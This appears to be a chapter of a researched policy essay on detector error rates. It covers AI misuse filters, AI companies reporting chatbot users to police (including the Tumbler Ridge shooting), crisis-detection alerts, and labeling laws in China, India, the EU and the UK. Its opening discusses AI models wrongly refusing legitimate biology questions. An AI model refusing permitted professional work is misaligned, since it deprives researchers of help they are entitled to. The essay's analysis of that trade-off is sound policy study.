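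The objection is weaker for biology, because Anthropic found in tests that Fable 5 could offer help unavailable elsewhere. But wrong refusals may also do more harm in biology. Anthropic sees biology and medicine as AI's greatest opportunity, and points out that scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A refusal that delays such research does more harm than one that only annoys a user, so a company that treats all wrong refusals as equally trivial will set its threshold too low for professionals.

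### What the law requires

No US federal law requires companies to run misuse filters on chatbots. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it does not prescribe classifiers. Governments can still press for stricter filters without such a law. For example, the government lifted its June export controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had worked with it on the new classifier.

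According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, Congress was considering three major proposals in early December 2026, none of which was law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

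Powers like these could make an effective filter a condition of release even if the law never mentioned one. They would also push companies towards wider margins, because a regulator is likely to hear about a dangerous answer but not from a biologist who gave up and used another model. A regulator could counter this by asking for false positive rates on professional biology and security questions as well as on ordinary traffic.

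## Reporting chatbot users to the police

AI companies also scan conversations for signs that a user is about to hurt somebody, and they report some of those users to the police. A false positive from a misuse filter only withholds an answer, but a mistaken report can send officers to an innocent person's home. Setting the reporting threshold too high can miss real threats, a risk that became the subject of public debate after a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026.

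### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account whose owner had described scenarios involving gun violence. According to The Next Web (2026), about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, and some of them saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others" and recommended contacting the Canadian police. The company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company. The user opened a second account, which OpenAI did not notice.

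On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI found the second account only after the police had released the attacker's name, and then handed the account over to them.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. She wrote that in June 2025 the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for telling the police. OpenAI had since loosened the rule so that a user no longer had to reveal the target, means and timing of an attack in the chat. Experts in mental health and behavior now helped with difficult cases. OpenAI would have reported the account under the new rule.

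O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months ago", so it probably began before the attack. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and regular reviews of the thresholds in the automated system.

### The number missing from the debate

OpenAI's threshold for reporting users to the police may have been too high, but the attack alone can't establish that. It is a single false negative, and it doesn't show how many false positives a lower threshold would have produced. Suppose OpenAI closed 10 accounts in 2025 that looked as dangerous as this one, and only this user went on to harm anyone. Reporting all 10 would have sent police to nine people who harmed nobody. If it closed 10,000 such accounts, the same policy would have sent police to 9,999 people who harmed nobody.

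The employees' recommendation is better evidence than the attack because they made it before anyone knew the outcome. But its weight depends on how often the same reviewers recommended calling the police about users who then did nothing.

No company appears to have published a count of accounts that looked similar but led to no attack. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI's latest post on the subject, from 30 October, omits the outcomes for the people the company reported and the number of accounts it banned or paused. OpenAI could produce part of the missing figure fairly easily. Diab's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* reports that the company agreed to review past cases to see which it should report under the new rule. Comparing the number of past cases that meet the new threshold with the number of known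 attacks would give a first idea of how many people a lower threshold catches for each attacker.

Such a count would still be hard to interpret. Someone who harmed nobody after a ban or a police visit may have been harmless all along, or may have dropped a real plan because of the intervention. Counting everyone who never attacked as a false positive therefore gives an upper limit on the number of mistakes.

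It is also unclear what a report would have achieved. Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University in British Columbia, points out that the police already knew the attacker well. Officers had made several mental-health calls to her home and had seized guns from the household, though the lawful owner petitioned to get them back. Hospitals had also admitted her involuntarily more than once.

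### A billion users, a thousand of them dangerous

Suppose that a company scans the conversations of one billion users over three months, and that 1,000 of those users are planning violence. Its detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% per user.

| | Planning violence | Not planning violence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 999,999 | 1,000,899 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 998,999,001 | 998,999,101 |
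| Total | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

Precision is 0.09%, so about one flag in 1,100 is correct. A company that reported every flagged user without review would give the police a million names, 900 of which would belong to dangerous people.

OpenAI reports far fewer people than this. On 30 October it wrote that it had made "over 200 law enforcement referrals" between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not say how many users or conversations the figure covers, which countries were involved, how many arrests were made, or how many referrals it made in any earlier quarter.

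If OpenAI's detector behaved like the assumed one, its reviewers dismissed about 4,999 of every 5,000 flags. For most of the 200 referrals to be right, they would have had to wrongly refer fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the innocent people flagged. Even if all 200 referrals were right, they would have dismissed at least 700 of the 900 dangerous people flagged. A process strict enough to protect a million innocent users will leave many real cases unreported. Tumbler Ridge was one of them, though in that case the company's leaders decided against a report that some reviewers had recommended.

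The real numbers may be very different. People planning violence may be rarer than one user in a million, and many of them may never mention it to a chatbot. OpenAI's automated threshold may be higher than the example assumes, in which case fewer innocent users would reach a reviewer and the software would miss more dangerous ones.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company decides which users to report to the police. Classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists flag accounts. Trained staff then read the flagged conversation and the user's other activity, and may dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. A smaller group of cases gets a deeper investigation using structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

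Two rounds of review can remove many errors. Suppose each round confirms 95% of the dangerous users and 1% of the innocent ones.

1. The first round passes on 855 dangerous users and about 10,000 innocent ones, so precision rises from 0.09% to about 8%.
2. The second round passes on 812 dangerous users and about 100 innocent ones, and precision reaches 89%.

But the second round may repeat the first round's mistakes, as stacked misuse filters can. If it wrongly confirmed 30% of the innocent people who reached it, OpenAI would report about 3,000 of them, and precision would be 21%. At five minutes per flag, reviewing a million flags in the first round would also take about 160 people working full time for the whole quarter.

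Violence referrals are a tiny part of what OpenAI reports. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to NCMEC for the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times the rate of the violence referrals. US law requires a company to report apparent CSAM once it knows about it, but leaves the reporting of violent threats to the company's judgment. The page also lists 28 emergency requests for user data from governments over the same six months, fewer than the number of tips about violence that OpenAI now volunteers in a quarter.

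### What happened to the people reported

Outsiders know about only a handful of referrals, mostly because someone was arrested or spoke to a journalist.

| Company | Place | What the user allegedly wrote | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Espírito Santo, Brazil | Plans, over two months, to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police | Held for 54 days, then released with an electronic bracelet; denies guilt |
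| Anthropic | San Francisco | That he had bought an AR-15 rifle, with Anthropic's CEO as the target | Banned; told a newspaper he was joking; not arrested or charged by 4 September |
| Anthropic | Bonita Springs, Florida | That she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office, and later that she had a new gun | Arrested at home and charged with a felony |
| Anthropic | South Korea | A threat against Anthropic's headquarters | Police visited and found no dangerous materials |

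The Brazilian case comes from Rijo. OpenAI chose two cases as examples of referrals doing good, this one and a cyberstalking case in Florida. OpenAI told the FBI about the Brazilian man, and the FBI told Brazil's justice ministry. His lawyer objects that investigators received only what the man typed and not ChatGPT's replies. The replies matter for judging a threat, because the same sentence means something different as an answer to a question than as part of a story.

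*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the two American cases from news reports. The San Francisco user wrote his messages on a Friday afternoon in August, and Anthropic notified the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. If the threat was real, he had the whole weekend to carry it out. The Florida user wrote her first message at 5:10 on a Saturday morning in September. Anthropic's software flagged her messages, and human reviewers read them and reported her. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the sheriff as saying she had admitted using Claude like a "diary".

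Whether these referrals were correct depends on what the detector was meant to find. The Florida charge is for making a written threat of a mass shooting, which is a crime whether or not the writer intends to carry it out. The flag may well have been correct as a detection of a criminal threat, but public information doesn't establish whether the user was about to attack. A company would calculate a higher precision if it counted arrests or charges as successes than if it counted prevented attacks, which nobody can observe directly.

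Anthropic was also a possible victim in two of its three cases, so it had reasons to report them unrelated to monitoring users in general. Any employer would probably call the police if somebody wrote that he had bought a rifle and named its chief executive. The threat to the company's staff was also plausible. Brinsa notes that, within days of the August messages, guards in the company's lobby intercepted a man who said that one of its executives would die. But being the target may lead a company to report threats that it does not believe. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), from a small local news site, reports that Anthropic filed at least nine police reports this year over threats to its staff and offices. Five concerned threats typed to Claude, and the company gave police the users' identifying details even when its security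 staff doubted that the threats were credible.

Users can't easily tell when Anthropic will report them to the police. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) quotes the privacy policy, which allows disclosure that is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property. The company's report on government requests uses a narrower test, danger of death or serious physical injury, and does not count referrals Anthropic makes on its own initiative. Brinsa, who does not think Anthropic should have stayed quiet in either American case, complains that its policies don't specify who decides whether to report a user, how quickly they must decide, or what threshold they apply.

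### The cost of a wrong visit

The South Korean case is probably close to the mildest version of a mistaken police visit. According to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026), Anthropic gave the FBI the man's messages and personal data, and a search found no dangerous materials. Two governments still obtained his conversations, and he may now have a police record in both countries. If the Brazilian man is innocent, as he maintains, a referral led to him spending 54 days in custody and losing contact with his son.

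A police visit can also cause harm. Officers who have read that someone owns a rifle and wants to kill people arrive expecting that person to be armed. In December 2017 police in Wichita, Kansas, shot dead Andrew Finch, an unarmed man, after a hoax caller reported a hostage-taking at his address. A company's referral gives officers more to check than an anonymous call, because it identifies the user's account and includes what they wrote. But many of the people a violence detector wrongly flags will be in distress, and an armed visit is a poor response to distress.

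### Signs of suicide and psychosis

Signs of a mental health crisis are much more common than plans for violence. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", and that about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI had announced earlier that month that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so these shares come to roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week, with some overlap.

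OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in how it measures them can change the results a lot. It added in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of unsafe conversations.

The warning applies to the estimates themselves if OpenAI got them by counting flags. Write p for the share of users the detector flags, with b, s and f as before for the base rate, sensitivity and false positive rate. Then p = b × s + (1 − b) × f, which rearranges to

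b = (p − f) / (s − f)

OpenAI did not publish s or f. The table assumes that the detector catches 90% of real cases and flags 0.15% of users in total.

| Assumed false positive rate | True share of users | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.17% | 100% |
| 0.05% | 0.11% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 33% |
| 0.15% | 0% | 0% |

If the false positive rate were 0.1%, which would be excellent for something as hard to judge as suicidal intent, the true share would be about a third of the published one. OpenAI may have corrected for this by having people check a sample, but those reviewers would have to agree on how to classify the conversations. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's answers in sensitive conversations, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, and judging whether an answer is good is arguably easier than judging a stranger's state of mind.

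How much precision matters depends on what the company does with the flag. If ChatGPT shows a helpline number to three people and only one of them is thinking about suicide, the other two lose a few seconds. That is a good trade, so a company can set a low threshold for showing the number. An alert to a parent may start a conversation that saves a child's life, but it can also do harm, because it reveals something the teenager chose not to tell the family, and in some homes the family is the cause of the distress.

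ChatGPT automatically offers crisis resources during a conversation, but when a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI notifies the parent only if both the software and trained reviewers see possible signs of acute distress. The parent does not get to read the chat. Without the human review, if the detector had a false positive rate of 0.1% a week and its errors were independent, a teenager who was never in distress would have about a 5% chance of setting off an alert within a year. The errors would probably be concentrated among certain teenagers instead, such as those who write dark fiction.

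Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that since July 2026, parents with linked accounts have also been notified when OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence, and that OpenAI is working on notices for temporary pauses. ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat automatically when the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings. Apple's threshold of 30 matches likewise required repeated matches before action, and both rules have the same weakness, since a single innocent activity, such as writing a war novel, could trigger all the required matches.

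These rules depend on another classifier, which estimates whether a user is under 18. An adult it mistakes for a minor can prove their age through an outside company, Persona. OpenAI has not published the classifier's error rate.

### What the law requires

US federal law permits a company to give a user's messages to the authorities in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. It does not require the company to do so or to look for such messages.

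Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots, which are built to sustain a relationship with the user, to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to crisis services. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has a similar rule. Neither law requires companies to contact the police. From July 2027, companies covered by the California law must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, but these reports won't show how many of the flags were correct.

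A coalition of prosecutors wants companies to go further. On 3 December 2026, Prosecutors Against Gun Violence sent letters to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). The 21 signatories, who include all five of New York City's district attorneys, asked the companies to block information that helps people get or modify guns illegally, to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms, and to refer serious threats to the police or a mental health crisis team. They also asked the companies to publish their firearm policies in one place and audit them. The requests are not binding. The prosecutors complained that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police about users who indicate a plan to harm others. OpenAI's April post does commit it to notifying the police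 of imminent and credible risks, but the company decides which risks qualify and can change the rule.

One of the prosecutors' requests would make false positives harder to correct. If a user expressed interest in firearms and showed violent or suicidal intent, the chatbot would enter a "crisis protocol" that the user could not undo by reframing the conversation or describing it as role play. This would prevent somebody planning an attack from escaping the protocol by claiming to be writing a story. But a user who really was writing a story would have no way to correct the mistake within the chat.

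In Canada, the shooting set off a debate about whether to require companies to report threats. The government first sought voluntary commitments. In early March Evan Solomon, the AI minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who agreed to set up a direct line to the national police and to work with outside experts on how the company reviews high-risk cases. Solomon also planned to ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine OpenAI's model. Diab describes two stronger options under discussion. Companies could be legally required to report threats to the police, or to an independent digital safety commission, where trained threat assessors would decide what to pass on.

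### Should companies have a duty to report?

One argument for a duty to report is that in June 2025, executives of a private company overruled employees who had read the conversations and wanted to call the police, and the executives did not have to explain themselves to anyone. A legal standard would apply to every company, and a court or regulator could check whether a company had met it. Canada already has comparable duties for doctors to report suspected child abuse, banks to report suspicious transactions, and internet providers to report child abuse material on their systems.

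The severity of the harm is another reason for a duty to report. If preventing one attack like Tumbler Ridge would justify 1,000 mistaken police visits, a company should report anyone with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying one out. The raw flags in the example, at about 1 in 1,100, are already close to that threshold before human review. But this calculation assumes that a report always prevents the attack, and Tumbler Ridge gives reason to doubt that, because the police had intervened in that household before. If a report works one time in ten, a visit is justified only if the chance of an attack is at least about 1 in 100.

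Diab argues against a duty to report because a chatbot company is in a worse position than a doctor or a bank. Violent language is very common in chatbot conversations, including crime novels, video games and venting. Professionals who assess threats find it difficult even with a person's psychiatric and criminal history and knowledge of their access to weapons, while a company has little more than "fragments of language". Under a legal duty, it would report anything ambiguous and leave the police to sort it out. The US rule on CSAM already has this effect, as Amazon's million false reports from its training data illustrate, and a reviewer could at least check those files against a definition. An independent commission would spare the police some of the work, but Diab objects that it would still depend on companies scanning everyone's conversations and would have only the same fragments to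 assess.

He also expects people to stop confiding in chatbots if anything they type could lead to a police report. That would be a loss for those who use them to work through dark thoughts. It would also make detection worse, because the people most likely to keep quiet or switch to a model on their own computer include those with something to hide. A smaller share of flags would then be correct, even with the same detector.

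Diab prefers voluntary standards, which governments would negotiate with each of the main companies with help from police and mental health experts. This avoids the incentive to over-report, but it leaves the companies to set the threshold for reporting, and their secrecy about that threshold is much of the problem. A voluntary standard would be easier to defend if it required them to publish how many people they flag, review and report, and what happens as a result.

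The police often have context that the company lacks, so the company's lack of context is a weaker argument against reporting. Suppose officers know of repeated crises and guns in a home, and would put the chance that someone there is planning violence at 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in a million for the average user. A flag from the assumed detector multiplies the odds by 900, which would raise the chance to about 47% for someone in that home and 0.09% for the average user. A commission that could check names against police records might learn much more from a flag than OpenAI can.

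That calculation assumes that the detector is equally accurate for both groups, which is unlikely. People in a mental health crisis who are no danger to anyone probably write alarming things more often than other users do. If the detector wrongly flagged 2% of them instead of 0.1%, the same flag would raise the chance to only about 4%. Combining flags with records would still help the police find the right people, but most of the mistaken visits would be to people with a psychiatric history.

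## Laws that require detection and the accuracy they demand

Companies and universities chose to run most of the detectors described so far, but China, India and the United Kingdom have rules that require online services to detect certain content, or that let a regulator order them to. None of these rules sets a maximum error rate. The Chinese and Indian rules cover AI-generated material, and a mistake usually results in a wrong label. The British rules cover child abuse and terrorism content, and someone could permanently lose their account because of a mistake.

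### China's three labels

China's internet regulator and three other agencies issued the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* in March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September 2025. Companies that generate content with AI must add an explicit label that people can see or hear and an implicit label in the file's metadata. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* describes, as background, fake videos of Xiaomi founder Lei Jun that drew more than 120 million views. In them, a clone of his voice complained about traffic jams and swore.

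Article 6 requires platforms where people post to check each file's metadata and add a notice that depends on what they find.

| What the platform finds | What its notice tells viewers |
|---|---|
| An implicit label in the metadata | The content is AI-generated |
| No implicit label, but the uploader declares that AI made it | The content might be AI-generated |
| Neither, but the platform detects an explicit label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected of being AI-generated |

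Only the third row needs a classifier, and its notice is the weakest. This reduces the harm from an error because the notice is accurate about the evidence even when the suspicion is wrong. The video also stays up, so an uploader who gets a wrong notice loses some credibility but keeps the audience.

The less harm a wrong label does, the lower the threshold for applying it can be. If m is the harm of leaving an AI video unlabeled and w is the harm of labeling a real one, labeling does less harm on average when the probability that AI made the video is above w / (w + m). If putting a definite "AI-generated" label on a real video is five times as bad as missing an AI video, the platform should be at least 83% sure before using that label. If a wrong "suspected" label is only half as bad as a miss, 33% is enough. The Measures let each platform choose its threshold and set no test for the detector.

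How much the graded labels help depends on whether viewers notice the difference between "suspected" and "is". Someone who already wants to dismiss a video probably won't. Plain text is even harder to judge because it usually has no metadata, so a platform has little more evidence than a university's AI-text detector does.

The Measures give an uploader no specific way to contest a notice. Article 10 forbids people to forge labels or to harm others' rights through improper labeling, a rule aimed more at deliberate abuse than at classifier mistakes. A separate 2022 Chinese regulation requires platforms that use recommendation algorithms to offer users an appeal channel with published deadlines. An uploader could try that, but would have difficulty proving that a video is real, because a real video has no implicit label and neither does an AI video whose maker removed it.

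### India's check on users' declarations

India's government notified changes to its IT rules on 10 February 2026, and they came into force ten days later, according to Bar and Bench. The changes followed an October 2025 draft and are meant to curb deepfakes and misinformation, according to the law firm Khaitan & Co. The strictest duties fall on "significant social media intermediaries", platforms with more than five million registered users in India. Before a post goes live, such a platform must ask the user whether the content is synthetically generated, verify the answer, and label the content if it is synthetic (SCC Online, 2026).

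The rules call for "appropriate technical measures" to verify the declaration but don't specify an error rate, test or auditor. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the rules also require large platforms to deploy technology-based measures that they previously had only to "endeavour to deploy".

Detection is harder when platforms first ask users whether their uploads are AI-made. Suppose users upload a million items, 100,000 of them AI-made, and the platform runs its detector on every item they declare real. The detector catches 90% of AI items and wrongly flags 1% of real ones.

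| Share of AI items that users declare | AI items left to find | Found | Real items flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 80% | 20,000 | 18,000 | 9,000 | 67% |
| 99% | 1,000 | 900 | 9,000 | 9% |

A flag is less likely to be correct when more users declare their AI content honestly, because their declarations remove AI items from the pool without reducing the number of real ones. In the last row, ten in eleven flags fall on users who told the truth. China's third label has the same problem, but a Chinese platform can label the content "suspected". The Indian rules provide only one label, for content the platform has confirmed as synthetic, so the platform has to turn an uncertain score into a yes or a no.

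A wrong label may also be hard to remove. To keep labels on deepfakes, the rules forbid platforms from letting users alter or hide labels, and a note published by Chambers describes the accompanying metadata as permanent. This duty makes no provision for authentic photos that a platform has mislabeled. The photographer would have to use the general process in the IT rules, complaining to the platform's grievance officer and then appealing to a government-appointed committee.

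The rules give platforms an incentive to label too much. A platform that knowingly lets unlabeled synthetic content through may fail its due diligence and lose its legal protection for what users post, whereas mislabeling a real photo has no comparable penalty. The word "knowingly" weakens this incentive by giving a platform a defense when its detector misses a fake. The rules also exempt routine editing such as color correction and compression, which should protect many ordinary photographs if the software can tell those edits from ones that require a label.

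### Real photographs labeled as AI

No law required Meta to label AI images when it began adding "Made with AI" to pictures on its services in May 2024. It relied mainly on signals that editing and generating software leaves in a file. The next month, TechCrunch reported that the label was appearing on real photographs. One was a picture of a basketball game by Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, who said Instagram had applied the label even though he had unticked it. He suspected that the cropping tool in his Adobe software had triggered it. Another showed the Kolkata Knight Riders celebrating a cricket title.

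The software had probably read the metadata correctly in such cases. The mistake was to treat the use of a tool with AI in it as a sign that AI had made the picture. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" in July 2024, and in September, for pictures that people had only edited with AI, it moved the label into a menu. So the metadata check that triggers the firmest notice in China can also mislabel a real photo.

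A classifier's error can have more serious results. In October 2023, after that month's Hamas attack, the Israeli prime minister's office published a photo of a baby's burned body. People ran it through a free detector, AI or Not, which classed it as AI-generated, and they spread the result as proof that the photo was fake. 404 Media asked Hany Farid, an expert on image forensics at Berkeley, who found no sign that AI had made it. Even an official label that said only "suspected" might have done much the same damage. Neither episode shows how often real photographs are mislabeled, and neither the Chinese nor the Indian rules require platforms to publish a count.

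### Marking at the source in the EU

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026). The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as is technically feasible, which again sets no numerical threshold. The duty has applied to newly released systems since 2 August 2026. In 2025 the Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time. A voluntary code of practice with more detail came out on 10 June, according to Dignited's *EU AI Act Now Requires Visible Labels on Deepfakes and AI-Generated Content*. A reliable mark would let a detector work more like hash matching, with few false positives, though a missing mark would be weak evidence of who made a file. *Transparency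 as Architecture* (2026) argues that marking is unworkable in some settings, such as fact-checking, where people and AI repeatedly revise the same text and nobody can keep track of which wrote what. The Act exempts AI that only assists with standard editing, but the paper finds that this exemption does not cover fact-checking systems.

### The UK's accuracy standards

Of these laws, only Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires a detector to pass an accuracy test. Section 121 allows the regulator, Ofcom, to send a service a "technology notice" ordering it to use accredited software to detect terrorism content in public posts, or child sexual exploitation and abuse content in public posts and private messages. For child abuse content, Ofcom can instead order the service to use its best endeavours to develop or find suitable technology. In both cases the software must meet minimum standards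 of accuracy, which a government minister approves on Ofcom's advice.

Ofcom's *Consultation* (2024), which closed in March 2025, asked what those standards should be. Its main idea was an audit, in which the developer submits evidence of how it built and tested its tool and an assessor grades it. Ofcom also considered adding independent performance testing, in which it or a third party would run all tools of one kind on the same files. Ofcom had worked out in some detail how to obtain the files and reduce the risk that developers had already trained on them. In May 2026 it advised the minister to adopt the audit and rejected mandatory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026).

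Ofcom's *[DRAFT] Minimum Standards of Accuracy* (2026), part of that advice, shows how the audit works. Sixteen objectives fall under four principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. For each objective, the developer answers a set of questions, and each answer earns 5 points for robust and comprehensive evidence, 1 for evidence with notable limitations, or 0. The assessor converts the points to a score out of 100. A tool passes if it gets

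- at least 80 on the objective about performance metrics,
- at least 40 on every other objective,
- at least 60 on each principle, and
- at least 60 overall, with weights of 30% for each of the first three principles and 10% for maintainability.

The last condition is redundant. A weighted average of four scores that are all 60 or more can't be below 60.

If the performance objective had five questions, a score of 80 would mean 20 points out of 25, which a developer could reach with full marks on four questions and zero on the fifth. That is demanding, but the marks are for evidence. The draft requires a comprehensive evaluation of the tool's false positive rate but sets no upper limit on it, so a developer with excellent records of a rate of 1 in 1,000 could outscore one with patchy records of a rate of 1 in a million. On a service that carries 100 million private pictures a day, the first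 tool would flag 100,000 innocent pictures daily and the second would flag 100.

Ofcom has some discretion to stop the first tool. The results must show that the tool can detect the content, and the developer must have used them to decide that the tool suits its intended environment. An assessor could reasonably mark down a developer who called a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 suitable for everyone's messages. Even after accreditation, Ofcom must find a notice necessary and proportionate for the particular service, and it may ask for independent compatibility testing at that point.

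A company that built its tool without access to the underlying data may be unable to answer questions about checking the tool's output against expert human judgment, looking for bias or processing data carefully. If Ofcom accepts this reason, it drops those questions from the score. The exemption is understandable because few people may lawfully handle abuse images, but it means a tool could pass without anyone having shown how well it performs on hard cases.

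### What the test files should contain

According to Ofcom's *Consideration of additional stakeholder responses to consultation* (2026), the UK's National Crime Agency wanted tests to use explicit ratios of harmless to illegal files, and Videntifier, a hash-matching company, suggested that developers report results against named databases. Ofcom prescribed neither a dataset nor a ratio, although it expects tools to run mostly where "there is predominantly benign data".

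A fixed ratio of file types in the test matters less than the agency's request implies. The mix affects a tool's precision, such as Thorn's 99.9%, but not its false positive rate, which Ofcom's draft requires developers to evaluate.

A tool's measured false positive rate depends on the kind of harmless files used to test it, and will be lower on landscapes than on family photos from the beach. The draft requires comprehensive and representative data, but the social network X asked for evaluation on its own platform. Ofcom replied that at accreditation it cannot know which service will use the tool. One respondent said that a classifier built to find sexual extortion may count solicitation of abuse images as harmless. Its measured errors would then depend on how the developer defined the category.

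### The Codes and unknown images

The government published the final standards, *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026), on 4 September. By mid-November Ofcom had not announced any accredited tool, so the section 121 power remains unused. Scanning is likely to arrive sooner through Ofcom's Codes of Practice, which list measures that services can take to meet their duties under the Act. The measures are formally recommendations, but a service that follows them counts as complying, and one that takes a different approach has to justify it.

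In June 2025 Ofcom proposed that larger services use "proactive technology", meaning automated detection, to find unknown child abuse images, grooming, fraud and content that encourages suicide. Under the draft criteria, each service would have to balance precision against recall (sensitivity), considering how many of its flags were false, how well it caught those errors and, for child abuse, the importance of not sending mistaken reports to the National Crime Agency. People would also have to review an appropriate proportion of what the software detected.

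These are the right things to weigh, but Ofcom did not say how much weight to give each. Smith (2025), in the legal commentary *Ofcom's proactive technology measures*, objects that the proposals describe a process without "any concrete parameters" for the technology. Human rights law requires rules that restrict speech to be clear, but under these criteria two services could choose opposite settings and both comply. In SCL's reprint, *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures*, he argues that software that has only a post and some platform data will always lack context, which for many offenses determines whether someone is guilty.

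In its *Statement* (2026), published on 16 November, Ofcom kept much less than it had proposed. Large platforms should look for unknown abuse images, but only in content that users share publicly, according to *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026). Mark's medical photos, which went to a private backup, would have been out of scope. Ofcom dropped automatic fraud detection because it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for abuse images. The decisions it lists do not include detection of grooming or suicide content. It will consult on other harms in spring 2027.

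Hash matching, the more reliable tool, will be used more widely. In May, Ofcom decided to recommend it for intimate images shared without consent. Its November decisions extend the recommendation to terrorism content and, for known abuse images, to more services, including pornography sites.

The penalty for a match has become harsher at the same time. Ofcom says services should permanently ban adults who share abuse images or groom children. It allows exceptions for victims and possibly for people who promptly report unwanted images, because a harasser could send such material to get the recipient banned. The match would then be correct but implicate the wrong person, as it did for the German users whose accounts criminals had hijacked.

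None of this is in force yet. The minister's statement to Parliament, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026), explains that either House has 40 days to object. The measures take effect 21 days after Ofcom then issues the Codes, which Martin expects in February 2027.

### Complaints of delay and of intrusion

Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, reports that the Act's supporters find Ofcom too slow and too cautious. The accuracy standards, for example, did not exist until nearly three years after Parliament passed the Act in October 2023. Campaigners also wanted Ofcom to require scanning on people's own devices, since abusers use encrypted apps. Ofcom answered that the Act gives it no power to regulate devices, but left open whether a technology notice could lead to client-side scanning. In September 2026 the government announced a separate law,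 still only planned, that would make device makers stop children from taking, sharing or viewing nude images (DCMS, *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws*, 2026).

Ofcom told a House of Lords committee that it must consult, gather robust evidence and take account of human rights law, and that this takes time. Smith thinks years of delay were inevitable once Parliament asked a regulator to write dozens of documents. The delay may also have prevented errors. Ofcom consulted on fraud detection for months before concluding that it was not confident enough in the tools to require them. A faster regulator might have required them anyway.

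Privacy groups object to more than the error rate. The Open Rights Group wanted the audit to cover harms that the scanning itself creates, such as weaker encryption. Together with the Internet Society, it also warned of attacks that recreate pictures from their hashes. Ofcom replied that accreditation tests a tool in general and that it would weigh the risks of a particular deployment before issuing a notice. Under the Codes, Martin reports, a platform with encrypted chats may judge a whole group by its profile picture, its description or coded terms that a police report supports. Ofcom acknowledged that this "may interfere significantly with users' privacy". An innocent member of such a group could be caught without having posted anything.

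### Who measures the errors

| Rules | What they demand of the detector | Who tests it | Maximum error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's labeling Measures, in force since September 2025 | A weaker notice for weaker evidence | The platform, if it chooses | None |
| India's IT rules, in force since February 2026 | "Appropriate technical measures" | The platform, if it chooses | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2), applying since August 2026 | Marks that are reliable as far as feasible | The AI provider | None |
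| UK Codes, expected in February 2027 | In the 2025 draft, a balance of precision and recall, with some human review | The platform | None in the draft |
| UK technology notices, available once a tool is accredited | Evidence of the false positive rate and other measures | The developer, with an audit by Ofcom or its appointee | None in Ofcom's draft |

The European Commission's 2022 proposal on child abuse, with its "sufficiently reliable" technology, would fit in the same table with the same last column.

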